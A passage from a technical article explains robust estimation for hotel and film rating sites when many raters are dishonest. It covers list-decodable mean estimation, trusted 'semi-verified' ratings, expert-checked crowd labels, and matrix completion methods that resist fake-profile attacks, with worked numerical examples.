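If ratings within each camp follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one star, independently at each hotel, then u is about 2.4 and one answer on the list is within 4.8 of the honest mean. This distance combines the errors at all 300 hotels and is equivalent to 0.28 stars at a typical hotel. The camps are 24.5 apart, so the list has exactly one answer for each camp. The mean of all the ratings is 14.1 from every camp, or 0.82 stars at a typical hotel.

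The proof requires on the order of d/α³ raters, where d is the number of items. Ignoring the constant factor, that is 8,100 raters in this example.

### How accurate the best answer is

The error depends on how far honest raters can be from their mean. If their variance in every direction is at most σ², then at most a fraction σ²/u² of them are more than u from the mean in any given direction. Setting this fraction equal to α/20 gives u = σ√(20/α), so the error is of order σ/√α. If extreme honest ratings are as rare as in a bell curve, a much smaller u is enough, and the error is of order σ√log(1/α). The table compares these rates with the bound 2u from the proof, in multiples of σ.

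| Honest share α | Rate 1/√α | Bound, limited variance | Rate √log(1/α) | Bound, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 28 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 89 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

When honest raters are a minority, even the best answer on the list gets worse as their share falls, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that this is often unavoidable. With an honest majority, by contrast, the error caused by dishonest raters shrinks towards zero as they become rarer.

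Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show with an example that σ/√α is the best possible rate when only the variance is limited. Suppose α = 0.2 and σ = 1. Independently for every item, 20% of raters give a score 1.58 above the item's average, 20% give a score 1.58 below it, and the rest give exactly the average, so the variance is 1. For any item, the 20% who scored it above average could be the honest raters, and their mean vector is 1.58 above average on that item and average on all the others. With 1,000 items there are 1,000 such groups, and any two of their mean vectors are 2.24 apart. An answer can be closer than 1.12 to only one of these vectors, so if a list has fewer than 500 answers, most of these vectors are at least 1.12 from every answer. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because a larger catalogue contains more such groups.

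For bell-curve ratings, the paper shows that no list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can improve on √log(1/α).

### Finding the list in practice

The method in the proof would have to check every possible group of 3,000 raters out of 9,000, which no computer can do. Charikar and colleagues gave the first method that runs in practical time in many dimensions, and its error is σ/√α up to logarithmic factors.

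Spectral filtering removes raters whose scores are extreme in a direction of unusually high variance. It must be modified when honest raters are a minority, because the scores in that direction may form several clusters, any of which could be the honest one. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use a *multifilter*, which splits the raters into several overlapping sets and guarantees that at least one has a larger honest share than before. The method then treats each set separately.

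The other problem is that an attack may not raise the variance at all. Suppose the honest raters have a variance of σ² in some direction, and the dishonest raters all have the same score there, at a distance D from the honest mean. By the variance formula used for filtering, the total is then

ασ² + α(1−α)D²,

which is no larger than σ² as long as D is at most σ/√α. With α = 0.2, the honest mean can be 2.24σ away from everyone else without any unusual variance. The paper detects smaller distances by using higher powers of the scores, which give more weight to raters far from the rest. For bell-curve ratings and a whole number t, this reduces the error to about α^(−1/(2t)), but the running time grows like (d/α) to a power proportional to t. The paper also gives evidence that a broad class of algorithms can't do much better. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* instead aims for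 speed on large data sets.

### Longer lists and smaller errors

Until recently, nobody knew whether a longer list could bring the error well below σ. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that it can when honest ratings follow a bell curve with the same known variance in every direction. With σ = 1, the length needed for a total error of η is

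exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/η²)),

where Θ means that the exponent is correct up to a constant factor. This length doesn't depend on the number of items. If the constant is 1 and α is 0.2, the list has about 13 answers for η = 1, 32,000 for η = 0.5 and 10¹¹² for η = 0.1.

The earlier proof doesn't work for errors this small because it needs the groups of raters behind different answers to barely overlap, and the groups behind two similar answers can overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues instead divide the space of rater vectors into regions, one for each answer on the list, assigning each point to its nearest answer. Let qᵢ be the share of a bell curve centred on answer i that falls in that answer's region. If answer i is credible, its region contains at least a share αqᵢ of all the ratings. The regions don't overlap, so these shares add up to at most 1, and the qᵢ therefore add up to at most 1/α.

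If the answers are far apart, each qᵢ is at least one half, so the list has at most 2/α answers. If they are close together, each qᵢ is small, but their sum still grows with the list's length l. In the simplest case, the sum is at least exp(cη√log l) for some constant c. This exceeds 1/α once log l is larger than log²(1/α)/(cη)², which gives the formula for the length. Most of the proof deals with less even arrangements of answers.

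Finding the list requires on the order of d^(C log²(1/α)/η²) + exp(L) raters, where d is the number of items, L is the length of the list and C is a constant. The running time has a similar first term and a second term that is doubly exponential in log²(1/α)/η². For fixed α and η, the running time is polynomial in d, which is how theorists usually define an efficient method. But for 100 items, α = 0.2 and η = 0.5, with all constants set to 1, the first term of the rater count alone is about 10²¹. The result shows how much information the ratings contain, but it doesn't give a rating site a usable algorithm.

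### One hotel or many

The guarantee is useless for a single hotel on a five-star scale. With σ of one star and α = 0.2, the rate σ/√α is 2.2 stars, even without the constant from the proof. Giving every hotel three stars is never off by more than two. Without reading any ratings, the operator could also list the scores 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and one of them would always be within half a star of the truth.

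No better method exists for this case. Suppose 20 of a hotel's 100 ratings are honest. Whatever those 20 are, the adversary can choose the other 80 so that each number of stars appears exactly 20 times. The displayed ratings are then the same whether the honest raters all gave one star, all gave five, or gave any mixture, so they contain no information about the hotel.

With many hotels, the operator can't cover all the possibilities in advance. Covering 100 hotels to within half a star each would take 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, evenly spaced lists of scores. The ratings reduce the possibilities to five answers, whose error doesn't grow with the number of hotels.

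The guarantee is useful only if it beats guessing three stars for every hotel, which has a total error of at most 2√d for d hotels. For α = 0.2 and σ = 1, the proven bound for bell-curve ratings is 5.2, which is lower than 2√d once there are at least seven hotels. With 100 hotels, this bound amounts to about half a star at a typical hotel. If the operator knows only that the variance is limited, the proven bound is 20, so the guarantee is useful only for more than 100 hotels. With 10,000 hotels, it amounts to 0.2 stars at a typical hotel.

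These figures hold only if the variance is at most 1 in every direction. In the earlier example with 100 items, differences in generosity raised it to 10, which would make the bound for limited variance more than three times as large.

### When nobody can choose from the list

An operator with a few trusted ratings can use them to pick an answer from the list, and one without any could pick at random. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) builds a list from non-overlapping groups, each at least half the size of the honest group. There are at most 2/α such groups, so a random pick is close to the honest mean with probability at least α/2. For α = 0.2, that guarantees only a 10% chance. The list of five guarantees 20%, and the adversary may have produced all four of the other answers.

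The operator could also publish scores only for hotels on which all the answers agree. This can help against an adversary who cares about only a few hotels and copies honest opinion on the rest. But an adversary with 80% of the raters can create four false answers that disagree with the honest one about every hotel, leaving nothing to publish. Agreement also doesn't guarantee an accurate score for any one hotel, because all of the closest answer's error could be at that hotel.

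The list is more useful if the camps are honest groups with different tastes. Suppose the three camps in the example are business travellers, families and hikers. Three stars for every hotel is then a correct average of their opinions but useless to each group, while the list has an answer for each. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* makes the same observation about data that fall into k equal clusters. With α = 1/k, any cluster could be the true one, so the list has to include an answer close to each cluster's mean.

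Charikar and colleagues use this to sort data into groups by treating each group in turn as real and all the others as false. This works when the groups' means are at least σ/√α apart, up to logarithmic factors. For groups of similar size, that is close to the separation the best fast methods needed at the time, although those methods assumed little or no false data.

A site can then let its readers choose, as Balcan and colleagues suggested. A reader who likes city hotels can use the first camp's scores, and nobody has to decide which camp is right. But the operator can't tell from the ratings whether the camps are three honest groups or one honest group and two sets of false accounts, because both cases produce the same data. The operator needs other evidence, such as proof that the raters stayed at the hotels.

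A site's raters may differ in taste, and some may also be dishonest. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) studies this case and points out that false data can imitate real groups, so a list of estimates that covers every real group must have more entries than there are real groups. If the smallest real group is 5% of raters and 30% of raters are dishonest, the dishonest raters can form six false groups of that size. The paper's algorithm estimates each real group's mean with error of the best possible order and adds few extra estimates to the list. It works particularly well when the groups are far apart.

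Readers can ignore a false group whose scores don't match their own experience, but they will find it harder to notice false raters who join a real group. Suppose 5% of raters are families, and another 5% are false accounts that copy the families' ratings at 299 hotels but add two stars at the owner's hotel. The two groups are too close together for the method to separate, so the list may give their combined average, which is accurate for the 299 hotels but one star too high for the owner's.

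## How many trusted ratings are needed to find the honest group?

When honest raters are a minority, an operator can narrow the possible scores to a short list but needs outside information to choose among them. This can come from *trusted ratings*, a small set that the operator knows to be honest, usually because its own staff made them. In the *semi-verified* model of Charikar and colleagues, the operator has a large set of ratings, of which an unknown share α is honest, and k trusted ratings from the same population as the honest ones. The operator could always rely on trusted ratings alone, so the larger set is useful only if it greatly reduces the number of trusted ratings needed.

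### Choosing from a list

Suppose that, in the earlier example of three camps that disagree about 300 city, beach and mountain hotels, each camp's average for a type applies to every hotel of that type. An inspector, whose ratings vary with a standard deviation of one star, rates four hotels of each type, and the operator picks the camp whose averages are closest to those 12 ratings. Any two camps differ by two stars on one type of hotel and by one star on the other two, so over the 12 hotels they are √24 ≈ 4.9 apart. The operator can pick a false camp only if chance moves the inspector's ratings at least half that distance, or 2.45 standard deviations, towards it, which has a probability of 0.7% for each false camp. Twelve trusted ratings are therefore enough to choose between complete sets of scores for 300 hotels, with at most a 1.4% risk of error.

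The risk of confusing the honest answer with any one false answer falls exponentially as k grows, so a longer list needs only a few more ratings. If honest ratings vary with standard deviation σ and each false answer is off by Δ stars at every hotel the inspector rates, then

k = (8σ²/Δ²) × log(l/p)

trusted ratings are enough to pick from l answers with failure probability p. For σ = Δ = 1 and p = 0.01, that is 50 ratings for a list of five, 92 for a thousand and 147 for a million.

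Charikar and colleagues also show how to turn a method that needs k trusted raters into one that needs none but returns a list of answers. The operator draws k raters at random from the crowd and treats them as trusted. All k are honest with probability α^k, so among roughly (1/α)^k draws, at least one is likely to be entirely honest. Running the method on every draw produces a list of that length, or 3,125 answers for α = 0.2 and k = 5. A problem that can't be solved with a short list of answers therefore can't be solved with very few trusted raters either.

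When honest ratings follow a bell curve, the long lists of Chen and colleagues reach a small total error η. About log(L)/η² trusted raters who have rated every item are enough to choose from a list of length L. Substituting their formula for L gives log²(1/α)/η⁴. Without the list, about d/η² trusted raters would be needed for d items. With α = 0.2, η = 0.5, 100 items and all constants set to 1, using the list reduces the number of trusted raters needed from 400 to 41. With η = 0.1, it raises the number from 10,000 to 25,900, so the crowd helps only if there are more than about 260 items. The crowd also has to be impossibly large (10²¹ raters in the earlier calculation).

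An operator can also use trusted ratings without making a list. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) studies computers that train a model together when some of them send false results. Its method filters the data until what remains varies strongly in only a few directions, then uses the trusted mean in those directions and the crowd's mean in the others. The averages of the three camps lie in a plane, so the camps differ in only two directions. Eight trusted raters would therefore bring the total error to about 0.5, compared with 6.1 if the operator averaged their ratings of all 300 hotels and ignored the crowd.

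### Why a single hotel gains little

For one score on a bounded scale, the crowd's ratings help much less. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) prove in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* that when ratings have different known chances of being false, the best rule, up to constant factors, uses only the ratings whose chance is below some cut-off. An operator with k trusted ratings and a large crowd, a share ε of which is dishonest, can either pool all the ratings or use only the trusted ones. Pooling gives an error of order ε times the width of the scale, while the trusted ratings alone give an error of order 1/√k times the width. Using only the trusted ratings is better once k exceeds about 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1 and 2 for ε = 0.7.

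An operator could verify existing ratings, for example by asking for proof of a stay, instead of making new ones. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (Black and Ye, 2025) lets the operator choose which ratings to check. Estimating to within η the share of honest raters who liked a hotel still takes about 1/(αη²) checks, or 333 for α = 0.3 and η = 0.1, however many unchecked ratings there are.

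Suppose half of the raters are honest and half of all ratings are positive. Honest and dishonest raters may both be evenly split between positive and negative ratings, or 60% of honest ratings and 40% of dishonest ones may be positive. A check on a positive rating finds an honest rater with probability 50% in the first case and 60% in the second. Each check therefore gives no more information about which case is true than one toss of a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time. Trusted ratings give more information in the camps example because each rater's opinions of different hotels are linked.

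### Finding the best items from sparse ratings

Most raters score only a few items. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, by Steinhardt and colleagues, handles this case with trusted ratings. An operator wants to find the best fraction β of d items, such as the top tenth, with quality measured from 0 to 1. At least αN of the N raters are reliable, meaning they agree with the operator on average and make independent errors. The others can collude and know how the reliable raters behave. The operator assigns about k random items to each rater, collects the ratings, and then rates about k₀ random items itself. These trusted ratings may also contain chance errors.

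With 10,000 items and 50 ratings per rater, two raters have only 0.25 items in common on average, so comparing raters in pairs doesn't work. The method instead searches the whole table of ratings for a pattern. A complete table would have one row per rater and one column per item, with a 1 for each item in that rater's top tenth and a 0 elsewhere. The reliable raters' rows would all be the same.

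The *nuclear norm* measures how much the rows of a table have in common. Any table is a sum of separate simple patterns, each formed by multiplying a list of rater weights by a list of item weights. The sizes of these patterns are the table's *singular values*, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A block of ones with *a* rows and *b* columns is a single pattern of size √(*ab*). If 100 raters all choose the same ten items, the norm is √1000 ≈ 32. If they form ten groups of ten, each with its own ten items, the norm is 10 × 10 = 100, although both tables contain 1,000 ones.

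The method has four steps.

1. Fill a table M with numbers from 0 to 1 so that the sum of each entry times the matching rating is as large as possible. Missing ratings count as zero. No row may add up to more than βd, and the nuclear norm may not exceed (2/(αη)) × √(αβNd).
2. Score each row by multiplying its entries by the operator's own ratings of those items and adding up the results.
3. Average the αN rows with the highest scores, which gives each item a fraction between 0 and 1.
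4. Round these fractions to a definite set of at most βd items.

Without the nuclear-norm limit, the first step would pick out only items that each rater happened to rate. The limit forces rows to share patterns, so each row draws on the ratings of others who seem to agree, and the raters' independent errors average out. The third step may choose some dishonest raters' rows, but this does little harm because those rows match the operator's ratings as well as the reliable raters' rows do.

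The operator rounds the fractions by placing them end to end on a line, choosing a random starting point between 0 and 1, and marking that point and every point a whole number further along. An item is chosen if its segment contains a mark. With fractions of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and a starting point of 0.4, the marks fall at 0.4 and 1.4 and select the first two items. Each item's chance of selection equals its fraction. The operator then compares the result with a second set of its own ratings and draws again if the chosen items do clearly worse than the fractions predicted.

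### Two attacks on the method

Dishonest raters can affect the reliable raters' rows only through the nuclear-norm limit, because the other limits apply to each row separately. Steinhardt and colleagues use two attacks to explain how they set the limits.

In the first attack, dishonest raters imitate the structure of the honest group. With 100 raters, 100 items and α = β = 0.1, the raters form ten groups, and each group gives 1 to its own ten items and slightly less to all the others. The honest group's pattern has a norm of 10, and the ten patterns together have a norm of 100. A limit of 10 would allow only one group's pattern, with no basis for choosing the honest one. The limit therefore has to be at least 1/α times the honest group's norm, to keep every group's pattern until the operator's ratings can be used to identify the honest group.

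In the second attack, raters give the highest rating to a random half of the items and the lowest to the rest. This works if the operator looks for all items above a certain quality without limiting how many each row can contain. In the paper's example, a group of these spammers adds 1.5 times as much to the total in step 1 as the honest group, but only 1.22 times as much to the nuclear norm, so the optimization would include the spammers first. If each row is limited to a tenth of the items, the same group adds 0.3 times as much to the total and 0.55 times as much to the norm, so the optimization would include the honest group first.

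### How many ratings the theorem requires

With a probability of 99%, the average quality of the chosen items is at most η below that of the true best items if, up to constant factors,

k ≥ 1/(βα³η⁴) and k₀ ≥ log(1/(αβη))/(βη²).

The first formula assumes as many raters as items. If there are more items than raters, k has to be d/N times larger. Neither number grows with the number of raters. The table gives both numbers for β = 0.1. It also gives log(1/α)/(min(α,β)η²), a smaller number of ratings per rater that Steinhardt and colleagues thought might be enough.

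| Honest share α | Accuracy η | Ratings per rater, proven | Ratings per rater, hoped for | Ratings by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 460,000 | 510 | 5,100 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 230,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 3.7 million | 1,200 | 5,800 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 100 million | 2,300 | 6,900 |

An accuracy of 0.1 is 0.4 stars on a five-star scale. A large site could pay its own staff to provide 5,800 ratings, but nobody can rate 3.7 million hotels.

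The number is so large partly because the proof uses a loose limit on the nuclear norm. Chance errors can change the total in step 1 by at most about √k times the nuclear norm, while the contribution of honest ratings grows in proportion to k. A looser limit therefore means more ratings are needed before the honest contribution outweighs the errors. To restrict the adversary's influence, Steinhardt and colleagues set the limit 2/η times higher than the first attack requires, but they don't know whether this is necessary. If the factor 1/η could be dropped, the same calculation would give about 37,000 ratings per rater instead of 3.7 million.

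According to the paper, its value of k is probably higher than necessary, but k₀ is close to the minimum. When α is at most β, any method needs about 1/(βη²) ratings from the operator. For α = β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, that is 1,000 ratings, compared with 6,900 in the table.

Reliable raters can also be harsher or more lenient than the operator, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order, but the guarantee is then weaker. Suppose items are either good or bad and a reliable rater identifies each correctly with probability 3/5. The expected ratings of good and bad items then differ by only 0.2, and the error bound becomes 6η. Keeping the error at 0.1 requires 6⁴ times as many ratings per rater, or 4.8 billion.

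The theorem also assumes that the operator assigns items at random. This is realistic for paid crowd work or AI judges, but not for hotel reviews, because guests choose where to stay and a dishonest rater will choose the hotel they want to promote.

### How small the honest share can be

With enough raters, each honest rater needs to score far fewer items. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider items that are either good or bad. Each rater scores r random items, and honest raters make independent errors at a rate of at most q. If there are enough raters, a fixed number of trusted ratings is enough to classify nearly all items correctly as long as

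α > 1/(2 − 2q)^r.

If each rater rates one item and there are no errors, honest raters must be a majority. With two items each, their share only has to exceed 1/4, and with ten, 1/1,024. If honest raters make errors 10% of the time, the threshold for ten items rises to about 1/357.

The formula comes from counting answer patterns. A set of r items has 2^r possible patterns of good and bad, so the average share per pattern is 1/2^r. An honest rater gives the correct pattern with probability (1−q)^r, so at least a share α(1−q)^r of the raters who scored the set give it. If this exceeds 1/2^r, the operator can rule out every pattern whose share is 1/2^r or less, whatever the dishonest raters do. At least one such pattern always exists. At the threshold, dishonest raters can make all 2^r patterns equally common, so the data give no information about which one is correct.

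For r = 2, suppose the operator has ruled out "A is good and B is bad". Then if A is good, B must be good, and if B is bad, A must be bad. Every pair gives implications like these, so each item has one value that would determine at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call it the *optimistic* value. Their algorithm first assumes that every item has the opposite value and checks a random sample against trusted ratings. If they match, most of the assumed values are right. If a sampled item's trusted rating differs from its assumed value, the item has its optimistic value, which settles at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats the process on the remaining items. For larger r, it reduces the problem step by step to smaller sets of items.

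The fast version needs about 4^r × log(1/p)/η trusted ratings, where η is now the share of items it may misclassify. For p = 0.05 and η = 0.1, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is 480 for pairs but 31 million for sets of ten. A slower version needs only about 76 for pairs and 260 for sets of ten. Both versions need on the order of d^r raters so that enough people score every set of r items. With 1,000 items, that is a million raters for pairs and 10³⁰ for sets of ten, so a threshold of 1/1,024 is impractical for a site that size. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a method could combine their low threshold with the much smaller number of raters that Steinhardt and colleagues' method needs.

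The raters outside the honest group don't have to be dishonest. In one of the paper's examples, a company has an old customer survey that doesn't record which customers were students. It can hire a few students to rate some randomly chosen products, then use their ratings to extract from the survey what students think of the whole product range.

### Using an expert to remove raters

If honest raters almost never make mistakes, a handful of trusted answers can be enough. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) train a program to answer yes-or-no questions using labels from crowd workers. When 40% of the workers always answer correctly, the method needs only one answer from an expert.

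Suppose all workers answer the same question. Dishonest workers make up at most 60%, so an answer with more than 60% of the votes must be correct. If neither answer has that many, each has at least 40%. The expert then says which is right, and the operator removes everyone who gave the other answer. This removes at least 40% of the original workers, all of them dishonest, so at least two thirds of the remaining workers are honest. In general, the method needs at most 2/α expert answers, or ten for α = 0.2.

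*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) extends this to honest workers who sometimes make mistakes. If their error rate is at most q, dishonest workers and mistaken honest ones together cast about 1 − (1−q)α of the votes, and this share becomes the new threshold for accepting an answer without the expert. Colluding workers risk removal when they answer wrongly, and their correct answers do no harm. The number of expert answers needed depends on α but not on the amount of data.

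The proof requires q to be below α/16, which is 2.5% for α = 0.4. A q that low may be realistic for questions with clear answers. But hotel guests disagree far more often, so removing everyone who disagreed with an inspector would remove many honest raters.

### Biased or predictable trusted ratings

All these results assume that trusted ratings reflect honest opinion. Suppose the second camp is honest, with averages of 2, 4 and 3 stars for city, beach and mountain hotels, but the inspectors prefer city hotels. If they rate city hotels one star too high and the others half a star too low, their averages are 3, 3.5 and 2.5, exactly halfway between the honest averages and the first camp's 4, 3 and 2. With a slightly stronger bias, the operator will usually choose the first camp, and more ratings from the same inspectors make this mistake more likely. Inspectors who rate every hotel half a star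 too low do not cause this mistake, because all three camps have the same overall average.

Steinhardt and colleagues define quality by the operator's opinion, so their guarantee covers agreement with the operator even if the operator is biased. Weighting raters by their similarity to trusted data can also reinforce bias. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes a method that gives more weight to data sources that resemble a trusted reference set. If that set is biased, sources with the same bias will gain influence.

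A small bias in the trusted data may be tolerable. *FLTrust* (2020) tested a method that uses a small trusted data set to protect a model trained on many people's devices. One experiment varied the bias probability, a setting that controls how far the trusted data differs from the overall data. Error rates under attack were 5% at a bias probability of 0.1 and no more than 8% at values up to 0.4. These were image-classification errors, so we can't infer from them how much bias a rating site could tolerate.

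An adversary who knows the trusted ratings can make them useless for choosing between groups. Zhao and Wan give an example in which the adversary replaces half of the honest data with their mirror images around the trusted mean. Suppose a hotel's honest mean is 4.0 on a sliding scale and the trusted ratings happen to average 3.8. The mirrored ratings centre on 3.6. Both groups are equally far from the trusted mean, so the operator can do no better than publish 3.8, the same score it would publish without the crowd's ratings.

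A false group can also defeat many tests if it knows which items the operator will check. If the group lies about 5% of hotels, 60 random checks have only a 4.6% chance of missing all of those hotels. But if it knows which 60 hotels the operator will check, it can rate those honestly and never be caught. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, warns that people with many accounts may recognize test questions and disguise themselves. Random checks also offer little protection against a lie about a single hotel. On a site with 10,000 hotels, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of including that hotel.

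Steinhardt and colleagues avoid the problem of prediction by having the operator rate items only after everyone else has finished. A site that collects ratings continuously can't do this, so it has to keep its trusted ratings secret and make new ones for randomly chosen items. Otherwise, dishonest raters can adapt to the ones they know.

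## Can a recommender fill in missing ratings when some profiles are fake?

Most hotel guests have rated only a few of the hotels on a site. To recommend others, the site has to predict the ratings they haven't given. *Collaborative filtering* makes these predictions from other people's ratings. The table below shows four people's ratings of four films, with question marks for the ratings the site has to predict.

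| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Romance 1 | Romance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 1 | ? | 5 | 5 |
| Cleo | 4 | ? | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |

A *nearest-neighbour* method finds the people whose ratings are most like the user's and averages their ratings of the film. Cleo's ratings are closest to Ana's, so the method predicts that Ana will give Romance 2 two stars.

*Low-rank matrix completion* fills every gap using the whole table. If we subtract three stars from every rating, each person's ratings become a multiple of one pattern: +2 for action films and −2 for romances. The multiple is 1 for Ana, −1 for Ben, ½ for Cleo and −½ for Dan. Ana's missing rating is for a romance, so it is 3 − 2 = 1 star.

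The *rank* r of a table is the number of such patterns needed to produce it. About r(n + d) numbers are enough to describe a table of n raters and d items. With 10,000 raters, 10,000 hotels and ten patterns, that is about 200,000 numbers for 100 million cells, so a small share of the ratings can determine the rest.

Suppose the distributor of Romance 2 adds a fake profile with the ratings 5, 5, 1 and 5. It matches all three of Ana's ratings, so it becomes her nearest neighbour and the prediction rises from two stars to five. The low-rank method also uses the ratings of Ben, Cleo and Dan, which all imply that Ana would dislike the film, so its prediction rises less. If everyone's multiples stay the same, the best-fitting pattern now predicts 2.6 stars instead of one.

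### Why nearest-neighbour methods are easy to move

Researchers call injecting fake profiles a *shilling attack*. Each fake profile has a very high or very low rating for a target item, and the profiles differ mainly in their ratings of other items. Attackers may fill in random ratings, ratings close to each item's average, or high ratings for popular items so that the profile resembles those of many users.

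*Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering* (Wang and Xu, 2012) divides these attacks into two classes. In a *targeted attack*, each fake profile looks honest except on a few items. In a *mass attack*, many of a fake profile's ratings can be false, for example because they are random. Targeted attacks work well against nearest-neighbour methods because these methods select the profiles that look most like the user's.

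Rating more items does not by itself protect honest users from such an attack. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) proves this with an artificial example in which all honest raters give odd-numbered products a 1 and even-numbered products a 0. Each honest profile leaves out some pairs of neighbouring products. For every honest profile, the adversary adds a copy that fills the gaps with the opposite ratings.

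When the recommender predicts a user's rating of the next odd-numbered product, it ignores honest profiles that skipped the product but still uses their fake copies. A third of the nearest neighbours are therefore wrong, and the recommender predicts 2/3 instead of 1. Even-numbered products cause no error, because the user's rating of the first product in each pair rules out the profiles that reversed it. The root-mean-square error is 0.24, or nearly one star on a five-star scale, however many products the user has rated.

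### Scattered errors and whole fake profiles

*Principal component analysis* finds the few patterns that explain most of a table. Its best-known robust version assumes that the wrong entries are scattered, and splits the table into a low-rank part and a table of corrections that is mostly zeros. If Cleo had accidentally given Action 1 one star instead of four, her other ratings would reveal the mistake.

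Every rating in a fake profile can be wrong, which leaves no correct ratings to repair it with. Guarantees for scattered errors require some correct entries in every row and column, so they don't cover fake profiles. But the site only has to stop fake profiles from affecting predictions for honest users, and it doesn't need to repair them to do that.

*Matrix completion with column manipulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2011) gives a two-step method for this problem. Its tables have one column per rater, not one row as here.

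1. If a profile contains many more ratings than usual, keep a random selection of them and discard the rest. This limits the influence of fake profiles that rate everything.
2. Split the remaining ratings into a low-rank table L and a table of corrections C. Among all splits with L + C equal to the observed ratings, choose the one that minimizes

nuclear norm of L + λ × sum of the lengths of the rows of C.

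The nuclear norm, the sum of the sizes of a table's patterns, is small when a few patterns explain the table. The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Correcting 100 entries by one star each adds 10λ to the total if they are all in one profile and 100λ if they are in 100 different profiles. Minimizing the total therefore tends to put all the corrections into a few profiles. The problem is *convex*, meaning that it has no false minima where a search could get stuck.

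Chen and colleagues prove that, under the conditions below, the method exactly recovers every honest rater's full set of ratings. It also identifies the fake profiles, except those whose ratings fit the honest patterns and therefore do no harm.

### How many fake profiles the split can tolerate

Let p be the share of items that each honest rater has scored, chosen at random. Suppose also that no pattern depends on just a few raters or items. This matters because an honest rater with unique tastes looks the same as a fake one. Up to constant factors, the method then works if

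p ≥ r log²(n+d) / min(n,d) and m/n ≤ p / (r^1.5 log³(n+d)).

The second condition limits the ratio of fake to honest profiles. This limit rises with the number of ratings per person and falls as people's tastes become more complex.

No method can do much better. Chen and colleagues prove that, on a site with as many items as honest raters, an adversary can make any method fail with probability at least 1/16 if m/n is 2p/r or more. The table gives the number of fake profiles at this threshold for 10,000 honest raters and 10,000 items.

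| Ratings per honest rater | One pattern | Five patterns | Ten patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |

With one pattern and 100 ratings per person, each item also has about 100 honest ratings. If slightly more than 100 fake profiles give one item a different rating but agree with honest opinion on everything else, no one can tell from the data which group is honest.

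With ten patterns, the raters might form ten groups of 1,000 with unrelated tastes. If one group is families, only about ten of them have rated any given hotel, and the other groups' ratings don't help predict what families think of it. An owner can therefore outvote the families with just over ten fake profiles that copy their tastes, even though the site has 10,000 honest raters. If everyone rates every item, the limit is still of order 1/r, because the adversary only has to outnumber one group.

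The proven guarantee is much weaker than these limits suggest. With all constants set to 1, its condition on m/n allows at most one fake profile in the whole table. The method did better in simulations. One test used a table of 400 raters and 400 items with four patterns, plus identical fake profiles that combined a real user's known ratings with made-up ratings for the other items. The method had consistently lower errors than ordinary matrix completion and the version for scattered errors.

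The method also worked with far more fake profiles when they were random and independent. In one simulation, it recovered the ratings of 200 honest raters among 800 fakes. Independent fake profiles don't reinforce one another, so they don't form a pattern of their own. This result doesn't apply to fake accounts that one owner coordinates.

### Plain factorization and noisy ratings

Many recommenders use *matrix factorization*, which fits a fixed number of patterns to the known ratings by minimizing the squared error. It has no separate table of corrections. Wang and Xu show that it can still tolerate a mass attack if the number of fake profiles is below about

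(√n / r) × (average squared rating / largest squared rating).

Here ratings are measured from the middle of the scale, and all patterns are about equally strong. If r is 10 and the last factor is 1/4, the limit is 2.5 fake profiles for 10,000 honest raters and 25 for a million. The tolerated share of fake profiles therefore falls as a site grows, whereas under the limit of Chen and colleagues it stays constant for fixed p and r, apart from logarithmic factors.

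The theorem also requires p to exceed 1/d^(1/4). With 10,000 items, each person would have to rate more than 1,000. In simulations with 1,000 honest raters, the error stayed small as the number of targeted attackers grew, but it rose substantially under mass attacks.

The usual evidence that factorization resists attacks may be misleading. Wang and Xu cite Cheng and Hurley's objection that the standard attacks were designed for nearest-neighbour methods and don't exploit the weaknesses of factorization.

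Real ratings also contain chance variation, so they never follow a few patterns exactly. Klopp, Lounici and Tsybakov (2014), in *Robust Matrix Completion*, therefore aim for a small error instead of exact recovery. They use the same kind of split but allow L + C to differ somewhat from the ratings. The operator doesn't need to know r or the number of fake profiles, only the largest possible rating. Let R be the number of honest ratings and F the number of fake ones. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the mean squared error over the table is at most

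a² × [ (r × max(n+m, d) + F) / R + ε ],

where a is the larger of the largest rating and the size of the chance variation. No method can achieve a better rate, again apart from such factors.

For example, suppose 10,000 people have each rated 100 of 10,000 hotels, r is 10 and a is two stars, measured from the middle of the scale. Without fake profiles, the formula gives a typical error of 0.63 stars. If 1% of the profiles are fake, it gives 0.70, so missing ratings cause most of the error in this example.

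### A limit that shrinks as a user rates more items

Yan and Van Roy take a different approach, in which a user's own ratings help protect that user. A new user's ratings act as a small set of trusted data about that person's taste, and each one helps the recommender decide which stored profiles to rely on.

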